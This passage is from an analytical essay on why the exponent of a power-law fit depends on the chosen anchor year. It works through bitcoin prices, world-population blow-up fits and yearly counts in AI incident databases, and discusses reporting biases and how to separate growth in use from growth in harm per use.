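where τ measures how long a handset takes to become obsolete. The number of users peaks at age η·τ. A handset with η = 1.5 and τ = 200 days, for example, would peak after 300 days. A theory of this kind therefore says when the power law should stop, which the fitted exponent alone cannot do. But it predicts only the shape of growth. Jin and colleagues still had to estimate each product's η from its sales, and they measured the rules of switching only for phones.

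### Bitcoin's price since the first block

Bitcoin is a digital currency that records transactions in a public chain of blocks, the first of which dates from 3 January 2009. Baquero and Menezes (2026), in *Bitcoin's Power Law*, counted days from that block and fitted a power law with an exponent of about 5.65 to 5,699 daily prices from August 2010 to March 2026. The price rose by about six orders of magnitude, and the fitted line accounts for 96% of the variance in its logarithm. On a typical day, though, the price was off the line by a factor of two.

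They then compared the power law with other curves, all fitted to the logarithm of the price. A lower AIC is better.

| Curve | Parameters | AIC relative to the power law |
|---|---|---|
| Three S-curves added together | 10 | −2,547 |
| Ninth-degree polynomial | 10 | −941 |
| Power law | 2 | 0 |
| One S-curve | 4 | +957 |
| Exponential | 2 | +6,480 |

Three S-curves have a better AIC than a power law on bitcoin's price, but this is only weak evidence that the price came in three waves of adoption rather than following a power law. Baquero and Menezes generated artificial prices from a true power law plus noise that resembled bitcoin's. The three S-curves had the better AIC there too, by 4,552, when a gap of 10 is usually considered large.

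AIC in its usual form treats each day as an independent observation, but deviations from the line persist. The correlation between one day's deviation and the next is 0.998, so a price above the line today will almost certainly be above it tomorrow. By the standard formula for estimating an average from such a series, 5,699 daily values carry about as much information as six independent ones.

*Bitcoin's Power Law: Weak Structure, Strong Forecasts* uses "weak structure" to mean that the price has had a steady average slope on a log-log plot, but the data do not single out a power law as the process behind it. Earlier work had used four tests to argue for a power law, including whether the slope stays stable over time and whether the price ratio between two dates depends only on the ratio of bitcoin's ages on those dates. Bitcoin passed all four tests, but so did an artificial series made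 from three S-curves.

Baquero and Menezes also test the anchor date. Moving it back a year from bitcoin's first block raises the exponent to 6.59, and moving it back 5,000 days, to 1995, raises it to 16.49. They conclude that the exponent fails a basic requirement for a structural law. This goes too far, because the exponent of a perfect power law would also change if someone counted from the wrong date, and nobody has a reason to count bitcoin's age from 1995. The first block is a better anchor than most. But they report only that it gives the best fit of the dates they tried, none of which were later. The fit was still improving as the anchor approached the block, so a later date might fit better.

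Bitcoin also has a proposed mechanism, from Santostasi and Perrenod, whose work Baquero and Menezes examine. If the number of users grows as t^a and the price grows as the number of users to the power b, the price grows as t^(ab). But a single S-curve fits the number of bitcoin addresses that hold money, a rough stand-in for users, far better than a power law does. Changes in price also tend to precede changes in the number of addresses by about two months. This counts against the theory that adoption drives the price, although such a short lead cannot settle whether it did so over sixteen years.

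### Forecasting prices outside the fitted data

Baquero and Menezes also tested how well the curves predict. For 1 January of each year from 2014 to 2024, they fitted every model only to earlier prices, then forecast up to 24 months ahead. The next table converts their average errors into factors, so 2 means a typical forecast was twice or half the actual price.

| Forecast | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
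|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change from today's price | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Power law | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Three S-curves | 1.9 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Today's price plus average past growth | 1.3 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 14.5 |

The power law predicted bitcoin's price poorly one month ahead, because it doesn't use the current price, but it did best two years ahead. The three S-curves fitted the past most closely, but they flattened out after the last wave they had been fitted to and failed to predict the next one. The ninth-degree polynomial had an average error of 6,773 orders of magnitude at two years.

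The last row of the table is essentially an exponential forecast, since it assumes that growth will continue at its past average rate. The forecast was far too high because bitcoin's growth rate was falling, as it does on any power law. Much of the power law's success may come from this falling growth rate, in which case another curve with a falling growth rate might have done as well.

The evidence is also weaker than the phrase "strong forecasts" suggests. Each horizon had only eleven forecasts, and at 24 months the power law's lead over the no-change forecast was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.079). People also proposed the power law for bitcoin after seeing part of the price history used in the test, so a forecaster in January 2014 would have had less reason to consider it.

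### What most AI series lack

The handset study is the best example to follow when fitting a power law to an AI risk quantity. It had launch dates that nobody could adjust to improve the fit, hundreds of separate curves, a control group of influenza outbreaks, and a reason for growth rates to fall in inverse proportion to the time since launch. A yearly count of AI incidents gives one curve with perhaps a dozen points, and neighbouring years are unlikely to be independent. Justifying a power law for incidents would require a reason for their growth rate to fall in the same way, counted from some particular event.

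A single AI product has a release date, and its number of users might well follow the handset pattern. But a risk quantity is usually the total harm from many products released in different years, so there is no single launch date to count from.

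## Why the exponent and the anchor year cannot be read separately

Without a launch date to count from, an analyst has to estimate the anchor year from the same data as the exponent. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted hyperbolas to world population, world output and six stock indices, where the unknown date is the blow-up date tc. When they searched for tc and the exponent together, they found many solutions whose typical errors differed by a few per cent at most, too little to choose between them. They called this fit "highly degenerate", meaning that many different parameter values match the data about equally well.

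Their remedy was to fix tc first, at a date such as 2050. They then plotted the logarithm of the data against the logarithm of the time left until that date, and read the exponent q from the slope. They wrote that this gives "reliable and unique results", but it gives a different exponent for each date.

| Stock index | q if tc = 2040 | q if tc = 2050 | q if tc = 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
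| S&P | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.40 |
| Latin America | 0.89 | 1.04 | 1.18 |
| Europe | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| Europe, Australia and Far East | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| World | 0.88 | 1.01 | 1.14 |

(The exponents describe the logarithm of each index, which Johansen and Sornette used to reduce the effect of inflation.)

Each row rises in almost equal steps. For the S&P, each year's delay in tc adds 0.015 to the exponent, and a straight line through the three values reaches zero in 1967, so the exponent is about 0.015 × (tc − 1967). The other rows follow the same rule, with rates between 0.009 and 0.016 and dates between 1964 and 1983. The rate comes from the data, but most of the rest of the exponent's value comes from Johansen and Sornette's choice of tc.

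They found it remarkable that the exponents came out close to 1, the value that an economic model by Michael Kremer predicts for population. Four of the six exponents are within 0.05 of 1 when tc is 2050, but none are when tc is 2040 or 2060. Fixing tc therefore hides the ambiguity without removing it. They published columns for all three values of tc, so readers can see the exponent change, which the 2050 column alone would not show.

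### Blow-up dates that move with the data

Johansen and Sornette also tried leaving the blow-up date, tc, free in a formula with an added constant. Fitted to world population, this formula gave a date of 2078 and an exponent of 1.9. The S&P gave 2067 and 1.3, and the Dow Jones gave 2068 and 0.27. They considered these dates unreliable and added oscillations that get faster as tc approaches. The new formula had seven parameters for 18 population estimates. It cut the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size and moved the population date to 2056.

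Their headline date, 2052 ± 10, comes from refitting this formula after adding or removing a few points at either end. Removing late points changed the result, but removing early ones made little difference.

| Last population estimate used | Blow-up date | Exponent | Years still to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 1.20 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 1.25 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 1.24 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 1.39 | 58 |
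| October 1999 | 2062 | 1.46 | 62 |

Thirty more years of data moved the blow-up date 28 years later, so it stayed about 60 years ahead of the last observation. The ± 10 excludes the fit that ends in 1970 because it disagrees with the others, but a forecaster in 1970 would have had only that fit. Population growth slowed after 1970, and a hyperbola can fit slower growth only with a later blow-up date and a higher exponent.

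The Dow Jones fits are even harder to tell apart. The best three have typical errors of 0.23582, 0.23584 and 0.23644, and blow-up dates of 2053, 2046 and 2067 respectively. The errors differ by less than 0.3%, but the dates span 21 years. Johansen and Sornette preferred the 2053 fit partly because its other parameters were closest to the values they expected.

The 1960 population equation has the same weakness. Its blow-up date was 2026.87 and its exponent was 0.99, but a date of 2100 and an exponent of 1.17 also give a "reasonably nice fit", according to *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model. That fit was judged by eye, but the arithmetic makes it plausible. Between year 0 and 1958, the population grows 28-fold with the first pair of values and 23-fold with the second, and population estimates for the early centuries are too rough to rule out either.

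Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, measured how loosely the data determine the parameters in such fits. They fitted the formula with oscillations to Hong Kong's Hang Seng stock index before the crash of 1987, and calculated how quickly the squared error rises as the parameters move away from their best values. It rises at least a billion times faster in the steepest direction than in the flattest. Moving tc and the timing of the oscillations together hardly changes the error. This explains why adding or deleting a single data point sometimes changes whether an analyst finds a bubble.

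They then generated 1,000 artificial series from the formula itself, with noise like the market's. The average estimate settled on the true blow-up date about 60 trading days in advance. But an analyst has only one series, and the estimates from single series had a standard deviation of about half the time remaining. If such a fit puts the blow-up ten years away, the 95% range runs from today to twenty years away, even though the formula is exactly right. When Brée and colleagues removed the oscillations from fits to real prices, the blow-up date became slightly less precise, so the oscillations don't explain the uncertainty.

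### The trade-off formula

A power law in time has the same problem, and a little algebra gives its size. Suppose a series covers a few years around a middle date tm. These data mainly fix the growth rate g. Since a power law's growth rate is α/(t − t0), any exponent and anchor year that satisfy α/(tm − t0) = g will have the right slope in the middle of the data. Solving for the exponent gives

α ≈ g(tm − t0).

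Moving the anchor back one year adds g to the exponent. For a hyperbola, the corresponding formula is q ≈ g(tc − tm), and the stock indices above follow this pattern.

The formula can be checked against fits to real bitcoin prices. When Baquero and Menezes moved the anchor back, the exponent rose by 0.94 for the first year and by an average of 0.79 a year over the full 5,000 days. Bitcoin's average growth rate over the whole series, 0.89 a year, lies between the two. The formula is only approximate over such a long series, but it accounts for most of the change in the exponent.

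### Calendars and spreadsheets

An analyst who fits y = A·t^α with t = 2023, 2024 and 2025 has chosen year 0 as the anchor, and may not have noticed. Under the trade-off formula, the exponent is then about 2,025 times the growth rate, so a risk quantity growing at 44% a year has an exponent of about 900. The curve is practically an exponential, because its growth rate falls by only one part in 2,025 each year.

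The same data give an exponent of about 620 in the Islamic calendar, which starts in 622, and about 2,570 in the Hebrew calendar, which starts in 3761 BCE. All of these curves make nearly the same forecast for 2030.

Software causes the same confusion with anchor years closer to the present, where the choice matters more. Many spreadsheets store dates as days since 1900, which gives an exponent of 55. Unix timestamps count seconds since 1970, which gives 24. The change from days to seconds doesn't affect the exponent, since it only rescales A. Numbering the rows of a table 1, 2 and 3 puts the anchor one year before the first observation and gives an exponent of about 0.8. Because this is below 1, an analyst using row numbers would conclude that the yearly increases are shrinking, while one using either date format would conclude that they are growing.

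### Seven curves through the same incident counts

The growth rate of 44% comes from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) gives its yearly totals as 149 for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the same figures for 2024 and 2025. Counts of reported harm are an imperfect measure of risk, but these illustrate how little three points constrain an exponent.

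Force a power law through the first and last counts. Its exponent has to be

α = ln(362/149)/ln((2025 − t0)/(2023 − t0))

and its forecast for 2030 is 362 × ((2030 − t0)/(2025 − t0))^α. With an anchor of 2012, the exponent is 0.888/0.167 = 5.3, and the forecast is 362 × (18/13)^5.3, or about 2,040 incidents. The next table repeats this for other anchors and adds an exponential and a hyperbola through the same two counts.

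| Curve | Exponent | Value for 2024 (actual: 233) | Growth rate in 2025 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, anchor 2020 | 1.7 | 246 | 35% | 1,210 |
| Power law, anchor 2012 | 5.3 | 237 | 41% | 2,040 |
| Power law, anchor 2000 | 10.6 | 234 | 43% | 2,520 |
| Power law, anchor 1956 | 30 | 233 | 44% | 2,990 |
| Power law, anchor year 0 | 898 | 232 | 44% | 3,320 |
| Exponential | none | 232 | 44% | 3,330 |
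| Hyperbola, tc = 2035 | 4.9 | 228 | 49% | 10,600 |

The power laws' exponents differ by a factor of about 500, while their growth rates in 2025 lie between 35% and 44%. Among them, a higher exponent goes with a higher forecast, but only very weakly at the top, where going from 30 to 898 raises the forecast for 2030 by only 11%. The exponents 5.3 and 4.9 are almost the same, but the second belongs to a hyperbola whose forecast is five times as high.

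The curve anchored in 1956, with an exponent of 30, passes through all three counts. A power law has three adjustable numbers (A, α and t0), so it can usually match three points exactly. A change of one incident can greatly alter the fit. If the count for 2024 had been 234 instead of 233, the exact fit would have its anchor in the mid-1990s and an exponent of 13. If it had been 232, no power law would pass through all three points, though a hyperbola would, with an exponent of about 93 and a blow-up date around 2230. Stanford HAI warns that the database's totals for past years keep changing, so the next update could easily change a count by one. The 1956 fit is therefore weak evidence that AI incidents have grown as the thirtieth power of the field's age, even though a workshop at Dartmouth College did launch artificial intelligence as a research field under that name in 1956.

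A power law is zero at its anchor year, so choosing an anchor takes more justification than a notable event, which can be found for most years chosen. In 2012, for example, a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and in 2020 the database itself opened. But the curve anchored in 2020 gives no incidents for 2020 or earlier, whereas Stanford HAI's chart of the yearly counts starts in 2012. Adding a constant, like the 340 in the AIDS formula, could repair the fit, but it would be a fourth adjustable number.

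### Why the middle count cannot choose

Two curves that agree on the first and last counts can differ only in how they bend in between. On a log plot, the slope of a power law falls at a rate of α/(t − t0)², which equals g/(tm − t0) at the middle date. A line whose slope falls steadily at a rate c rises above the straight line between its endpoints by c·h²/2, where h is half the width of the window. The bend is therefore about

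g·h²/(2(tm − t0)).

With a 2012 anchor, g is 0.444, h is one year and tm − t0 is 12 years, so the bend is just under 2%, or about four incidents. To distinguish this curve from an exponential, which has no bend, an analyst would have to know the true level of incidents in 2024 to within a few cases.

If incidents happen independently, a yearly count typically varies by about its own square root. For 233 incidents that is 15, or about 7%. The first and last counts are noisy too, which brings the standard error of the bend to about 8%. The bend in the actual counts is 0.3%. Shifting it by one standard error in one direction gives a power law anchored in 2021, and shifting it as far in the other gives a hyperbola that becomes infinite around the end of 2026.

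Even 7% is optimistic, because real incidents come in clusters. One new product or widely copied scam can produce dozens of reports. Editors' choices about what to include add more variation.

### How long the series would have to be

The bend grows roughly with the square of the length of the series, so more years help a great deal. Suppose incidents really do follow the power law anchored in 2012, and each yearly count has an independent error of 7%. The usual way to detect a bend is to fit a parabola to the logarithms of the counts. For n yearly counts with errors of size σ, the standard error of the parabola's squared term is

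σ/√(n(n² − 1)(n² − 4)/180).

Multiplying by h² turns this into a standard error for the bend.

| Counts used | Bend | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | 2% | 9% |
| 2023 to 2027 | 6% | 7% |
| 2023 to 2029 | 12% | 7% |
| 2023 to 2031 | 19% | 6% |

After nine years, the bend is about three standard errors from zero, which is enough to distinguish an anchor of 2012 from an exponential fairly reliably. By then the actual count for 2030 is known, so a forecast for that year is no longer needed. Distinguishing an anchor of 2012 from one of 2000, and so an exponent of 5 from one of 11, takes about 15 years. If the yearly errors are 20% instead of 7%, even distinguishing the 2012 anchor from an exponential takes about 16 years.

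Monthly counts from the same three years would add little, because they would cover nearly the same span and the same total number of incidents. How degenerate a fit is depends on the dates of the observations as well as on the formula, and *The geometry of sloppiness* (2016) makes the same point about fitted models in general. Counts from before 2023 would help by lengthening the series, if the database collected incidents in much the same way then.

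These estimates assume that an unusually high count one year has no bearing on the next. *Deceleration without identification* (Baquero and Menezes, 2026) examines what happens when deviations last for years. It uses 15.7 years of weekly bitcoin prices to estimate how often a test would detect a power law with the published exponent, if one existed, against the alternative of a constant average growth rate. Even an ideal test, built with exact knowledge of what to look for, would succeed only 34% to 43% of the time now, and 64% to 86% by 2046, when the record would be more than twice as long. The paper's own test, built without that knowledge, would succeed 26% of the time now and 46% to 75% by 2046.

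The figures apply to tests based on the price's slow movements and to the kinds of deviation that Baquero and Menezes allowed for. AI incidents may well be less persistent than bitcoin prices, but nobody can measure that from three yearly counts, so the estimate of nine years is close to a best case.

### Why a high R² does not settle it

People often support a power-law fit with R², the share of the variation in the data that the fitted line accounts for. On a log-log plot of the three incident counts, every power law in the table of seven curves has an R² of at least 0.995, even though the exponents range from 1.7 to 898. An analyst could therefore publish any of those exponents with an excellent R².

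R² is so high because it compares the fitted line with a horizontal one. When the data have more than doubled, almost any rising curve fits far better than a horizontal line, so a high R² mainly confirms growth. The small bend determines whether the growth rate is falling, steady or rising, but it contributes almost nothing to R².

Persistent deviations make R² even less informative. Baquero and Menezes simulated 1,000 price histories with bitcoin's average growth and volatility but no power law. The expected growth rate was constant, and each deviation carried over in full to the following week. They then fitted a power law to each history, counting time from bitcoin's first block as before. The median R² was 0.90, and 14% of the histories had a higher R² than bitcoin's own 0.956. The fitted exponents had a median of 6.1, and 90% were between 3.4 and 9.2. The exponent for the real weekly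 prices is 5.5. One might therefore expect a high R² and an exponent of about that size from bitcoin even if its price doesn't follow a power law.

In these simulations the anchor was fixed in advance. An analyst who tries several anchors and keeps the one that makes the log-log plot straightest will get an even higher R², but the line will be straight partly because the anchor was chosen to make it so.

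Comparing curves is more useful than looking at one curve's R², but it may not show which one fits best. Baquero and Menezes fitted five trends to the weekly prices, and four had nearly the same likelihood, meaning the observed prices were about equally probable under each. Their central forecasts for the end of 2030 ranged from about $85,000 to about $1,000,000.

Power laws for the sizes of things have a similar history. In their earlier paper, Baquero and Menezes cite a test by Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset of about 1,000 real-world networks, many of which researchers had described as following a power law. A lognormal distribution fitted 88% of the networks at least as well as a power law did.

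### How to check a fit

Anyone fitting a power law to a risk quantity should first choose one measure of error and use it for every curve. Fitting in log space counts a 10% miss in a quiet early year as heavily as a 10% miss last year. Fitting raw counts gives most weight to the latest and largest ones. For incidents, a Poisson likelihood is a sensible compromise because it allows for larger percentage errors in small counts. A power law's R² in log space cannot be compared with an exponential's R² on raw counts.

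The next step is to fit the curve for a whole grid of anchors. For each anchor, the analyst finds the best A and α and records the error and the forecast. Equal steps in years make a poor grid, because anchors of 1800 and 1900 give almost the same curve while 2020 and 2021 give very different ones. It works better to write the curve as

y = ym(1 + s·x)^(g/s)

where x is the number of years since the middle date, ym and g are the level and growth rate at that date, and s is 1/(tm − t0). A positive s gives a power law with exponent g/s. As s goes to zero the curve becomes an exponential, and a negative s gives a hyperbola that blows up when x reaches −1/s. Equal steps in s cover all three families without a gap.

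Writing the curve this way keeps the uncertainty about the bend out of the estimate of g, though it adds no information about the bend itself. For the incident counts, g is 0.44 with a standard error of 0.05, so the growth rate is fairly well known. But s is 0.01 with a standard error of about 0.37, so even its sign is unknown. Brée and colleagues mention that rewriting the formula can fix some degenerate models, though they could not do it for theirs.

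The analyst can then plot both the error and the forecast against s. If the error is nearly flat over a range in which the forecast goes from 1,210 to 10,600, the data do not determine the forecast. To define "nearly flat", the analyst can keep every set of parameters that fits at least as well as some cutoff. *The geometry of sloppiness* describes the resulting set as a likelihood-based confidence region. For a 95% range on a single parameter, the usual cutoff is a log-likelihood within 1.92 of the best. *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast* (2016), a study of financial bubbles, gives the range for the exponent together with the corresponding blow-up date. Ranges for an anchor year and its exponent should likewise be reported together.

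Holding out the latest data gives a more direct test. Suppose an analyst at the end of 2024 had only the counts of 149 and 233. A power law anchored in 2020 would have predicted 330 incidents for 2025, and one anchored in 2012 would have predicted 352. The exponential would have predicted 364, and the hyperbola with tc = 2035 would have predicted 380. The actual count was 362, closest to the exponential's prediction. But counting noise in the first two years alone makes that prediction uncertain by about 15%, or 55 incidents, which is more than the range of the four predictions. A longer series would allow tests with several held-out years and several starting points.

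It also helps to refit the curve over different windows, as Johansen and Sornette did when they dropped their latest population estimates. If the anchor or blow-up date keeps moving with the end of the data, the fit fails this check. A date that moves only a little is mildly reassuring, but the spread of dates is not a probability range. Brée and colleagues object to treating it as one because estimates from overlapping windows of a single series may vary by less than their true error.

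The analyst should report the growth rate first, with its date and range. Epidemiologists have also had to deal with arbitrary start dates when comparing countries. *A parsimonious description and cross-country analysis of COVID-19 epidemic curve* (2020) starts each country's clock on the first day that deaths exceed one per million, and some of the fitted parameters depend on that choice. It proposes comparing the countries' growth rates when each had the same number of deaths per million. Two incident databases of different ages could be compared in the same way, at the same yearly count, without an anchor year.

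For the AI Incident Database, the continuous growth rate in 2024 was 44% a year, with a 95% range of 35% to 54% that accounts only for counting noise. With compounding, that range means the yearly count was rising by 42% to 71% a year and doubling every 1.3 to 2 years. Anyone who still quotes an exponent should give its anchor year in the same phrase, such as "5.3, counting from 2012", and put the forecasts from other anchors next to it.

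## AI incident counts as a measure of risk

The estimate that incidents in the AI Incident Database grow by 44% a year accounts only for counting noise. Treating this as growth in risk also assumes that the database catches the same share of incidents every year, and that the growth isn't simply due to people using AI more. Both assumptions are doubtful, and the errors they cause can be much larger than the noise.

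### How the two main databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, and human editors decide whether an AI system was involved closely enough for a case to qualify. According to Stanford HAI, this produces good records, but editors add cases slowly, and coverage favours English-language media and prominent events. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) mentions that the database also ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage submissions, so the count depends partly on how hard volunteers look for incidents.

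The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to search news reports in many languages instead of relying on submissions. The OECD uses "incident" only for events in which AI led to harm, and calls a potential danger a "hazard". The AI Incident Database also counts near misses as incidents.

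The AI Incident Database has 362 incidents for 2025, after fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The OECD monitor recorded 435 in January 2026, its highest monthly figure, with a six-month average of 326. That average equals about 3,900 a year, nearly eleven times the AI Incident Database's 2025 total. The January peak was a third above the average, so starting or ending a fit on a single month can change the result considerably.

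The mix of cases is changing too. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's cases by cause and type of harm. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents. The share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by an AI system's lack of ability or robustness fell over the same period. The total therefore increasingly reflects how people misuse AI rather than how often AI systems fail on their own.

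A change in the mix of incidents can change the exponent. If two kinds of incident follow power laws with the same anchor year but different exponents, their total does not follow a power law. Suppose the two kinds are equally common now and have exponents of 2 and 8. The total currently grows as if its exponent were 5, and that figure rises towards 8 as the faster-growing kind makes up more of the total, even though each kind still follows its own curve.

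### Missing cases and revised totals

The AI Incident Database opened in 2020, so its contributors had to search for older cases. They probably missed more of these than of recent ones, since an obscure news story from 2016 is harder to find in 2021 than it was at the time. Missing early cases make growth look faster than it was. For example, with the anchor fixed at 2012, missing half of the 2018 incidents adds 0.9 to an exponent calculated from the 2018 and 2025 counts.

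The gaps in the latest years come instead from delays in adding incidents to the database. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an average delay of 170 days for incidents involving self-driving cars. For deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, images or recordings, the median delay since 2021 was one day. A total taken soon after the end of the year will therefore miss more of some kinds of incident than of others, and will make recent growth look too slow.

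Totals for past years also change. The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025) gave 265 incidents for 2024 in a count from July 2025, while Stanford HAI's 2026 report gives 233. Editors keep adding cases, so the later publication would normally have the higher figure. The 233 may come from an older copy of the data, or the two counts may assign incidents to years differently.

The difference of 32 incidents greatly changes the recent trend. With 233 incidents in 2024, the count rose by 56% that year and 55% the next. With 265, it rose by 78% and then 37%, so growth slowed sharply. The next table shows how revisions affect the counts of 149, 233 and 362 for 2023 to 2025. The middle column fixes the anchor at 2012 and uses only the first and last counts. The right-hand column gives the curve that passes through all three.

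| Counts | Exponent, counting from 2012 | Curve through all three counts |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 5.3 | Power law, exponent 30, anchor 1956 |
| 10% more incidents in 2023 | 4.7 | Hyperbola, blow-up date 2028.5 |
| 10% more incidents in 2025 | 5.9 | Hyperbola, blow-up date 2029.6 |
| 265 incidents in 2024 | 5.3 | Power law, exponent 0.7, anchor 2022.2 |

When the anchor is fixed, missing early cases raise the exponent and missing recent cases lower it, so the two errors partly cancel. They do not cancel when the analyst also estimates the anchor, because a gap at either end of the series makes the middle look too high. This bends the curve downward on a log plot, and the fit gives a later anchor and a lower exponent. In this series, filling either gap by 10% turns the power law into a hyperbola that becomes infinite before 2030.

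The count of 265 has the opposite effect. It gives an exponent of 0.7, which means the yearly increases are already shrinking, and a forecast of about 740 incidents for 2030 instead of 2,990. This fit mixes counts from different dates, and a full recount might raise the counts for 2023 and 2025 as well. But an analyst who copied the three figures from three published sources could easily mix them in the same way.

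### Use, harm per use and reporting

Even a complete list of reported incidents would not measure risk directly. The number of recorded incidents N is a product of three factors,

N = U × h × r

where U is the amount of use, h the harm per use, and r the chance that a harmful event ends up in the database. Someone who asks whether AI is getting more dangerous may mean h, the danger each time a person uses it, or U × h, the total harm. The database gives only N.

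Suppose that each factor follows a power law from the same anchor year, with exponents a, b and c. Multiplying powers of the same quantity adds their exponents, so

N ∝ (t − t0)^(a + b + c).

A fit to N can estimate the sum but cannot divide it between the three factors. The exponent of 5.3 counted from 2012 could arise in any of these ways:

| What is happening | Use | Harm per use | Reporting | Total |
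|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes safer but spreads quickly | 9 | −4 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| AI becomes more dangerous | 3 | 2 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| Journalists report more of the harm | 3 | 0 | 2.3 | 5.3 |

Harm per use falls by almost half between 2023 and 2025 in the first row and rises by 40% in the second, yet both produce the same incident counts in every year.

The shared anchor is convenient but rather unrealistic. The database opened in 2020, while mass use of chatbots began with ChatGPT in late 2022. A product of power laws with different anchors is not itself a power law. Growth rates are easier to work with because they require no anchor. The growth rate of N is the sum of the growth rates of U, h and r, whatever curves they follow.

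### Testing the counts on self-driving cars

To separate the factors, an analyst needs independent measurements of at least two of them. California provides these for self-driving cars. Companies that test them on public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and must also report the miles their cars drive. Mandatory reporting keeps r high and steady, and the mileage measures U.

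Abraham and colleagues compared the DMV's monthly collision counts with the monthly number of self-driving cases in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most four cases in a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.12. Allowing for reporting delays of up to six months raised it to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

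They also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", using the same rules for both series. The phases agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the database also includes Tesla crashes under human supervision and some crashes outside California. Still, with so few cases a month, one heavily reported crash can look like a change in the trend.

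Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents stayed roughly flat while incidents per million miles declined. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growing deployment rather than growing danger drives the counts. But the decline in the per-mile rate had a p-value of 0.27, so a trend of that size would often appear by chance.

Their other case study, on deepfakes, had no official figures for use, so they estimated it from the popularity of eight open-source deepfake tools on the software site GitHub. They estimated public attention from Google searches. After adjusting for both, they found that incidents jumped to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for 43 months. The raw counts surged only in 2023. If the adjustment is right, a smooth power law would be the wrong curve for deepfake risk, which rose in a step. But popularity on GitHub measures the interest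 of programmers, and many people who make deepfakes never visit the site.

### Harmful chatbot conversations

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate harm from use. They estimate that conversations in which Americans told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. They count a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them, and estimate that harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of harmful conversations therefore grew by a factor of 1.7, while the share that were harmful fell by almost half.

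These totals are estimates. OpenAI has said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and Mengesha and colleagues applied that percentage to all chatbots in both years. They based the share of poor responses on results that OpenAI had published for its own models, assuming 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The estimated fall in harm per use comes entirely from those three percentages, so its accuracy depends on OpenAI's tests. The fall came suddenly, after nineteen flat months, when OpenAI changed its default model. A power law fitted to the two yearly averages would show this sudden drop as a gradual decline.

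The incident databases give very different pictures of the same two years:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Instances described in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | at least 5,000 times |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | almost 10 times |
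| Separate individual cases, OECD monitor | 1 | 3 | 3 times |

The number of instances jumped because two entries from 2025 described large groups, one of them based on OpenAI's own statement about its users. Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles about the problem from the OECD monitor's 77 entries, which left three individual cases. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many, and here the choice changes the growth by a factor of more than 800.

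If the estimates are roughly right, a harmful conversation was 3.6 times as likely to produce an entry in the AI Incident Database in 2025 as in 2024. Lawsuits and press coverage would explain such a rise. The increase in reporting made the growth in harm look larger than it was. Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the use estimates. Their model then gave a 59% probability that use was rising while harm per use fell, and a 10% probability that both were rising. The data were inconclusive in the remaining 32%.

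### Comparing incidents with usage

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) attempts the same separation for advanced AI as a whole. The paper is about insuring AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and insurers would like an equivalent of deaths per mile driven. Its incident index combines four series: generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and enforcement figures, such as banned accounts, from OpenAI and from Anthropic. Its usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on access to models.

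From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by 80%. If each index followed a power law in years since 2012, the exponent would be 17.7 for usage and 7.9 for incidents. The combined exponent for harm per use and reporting would then be 7.9 minus 17.7, or −9.8.

Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio with each series left out in turn, and it fell every time, to between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. This shows that no single series produces the result, but the check is less able to detect errors that several series share. Cases in the AI Incident Database and lawsuits both depend on someone noticing a harm and thinking it worth pursuing, so if people become used to AI failures, both will count a smaller share of the harms.

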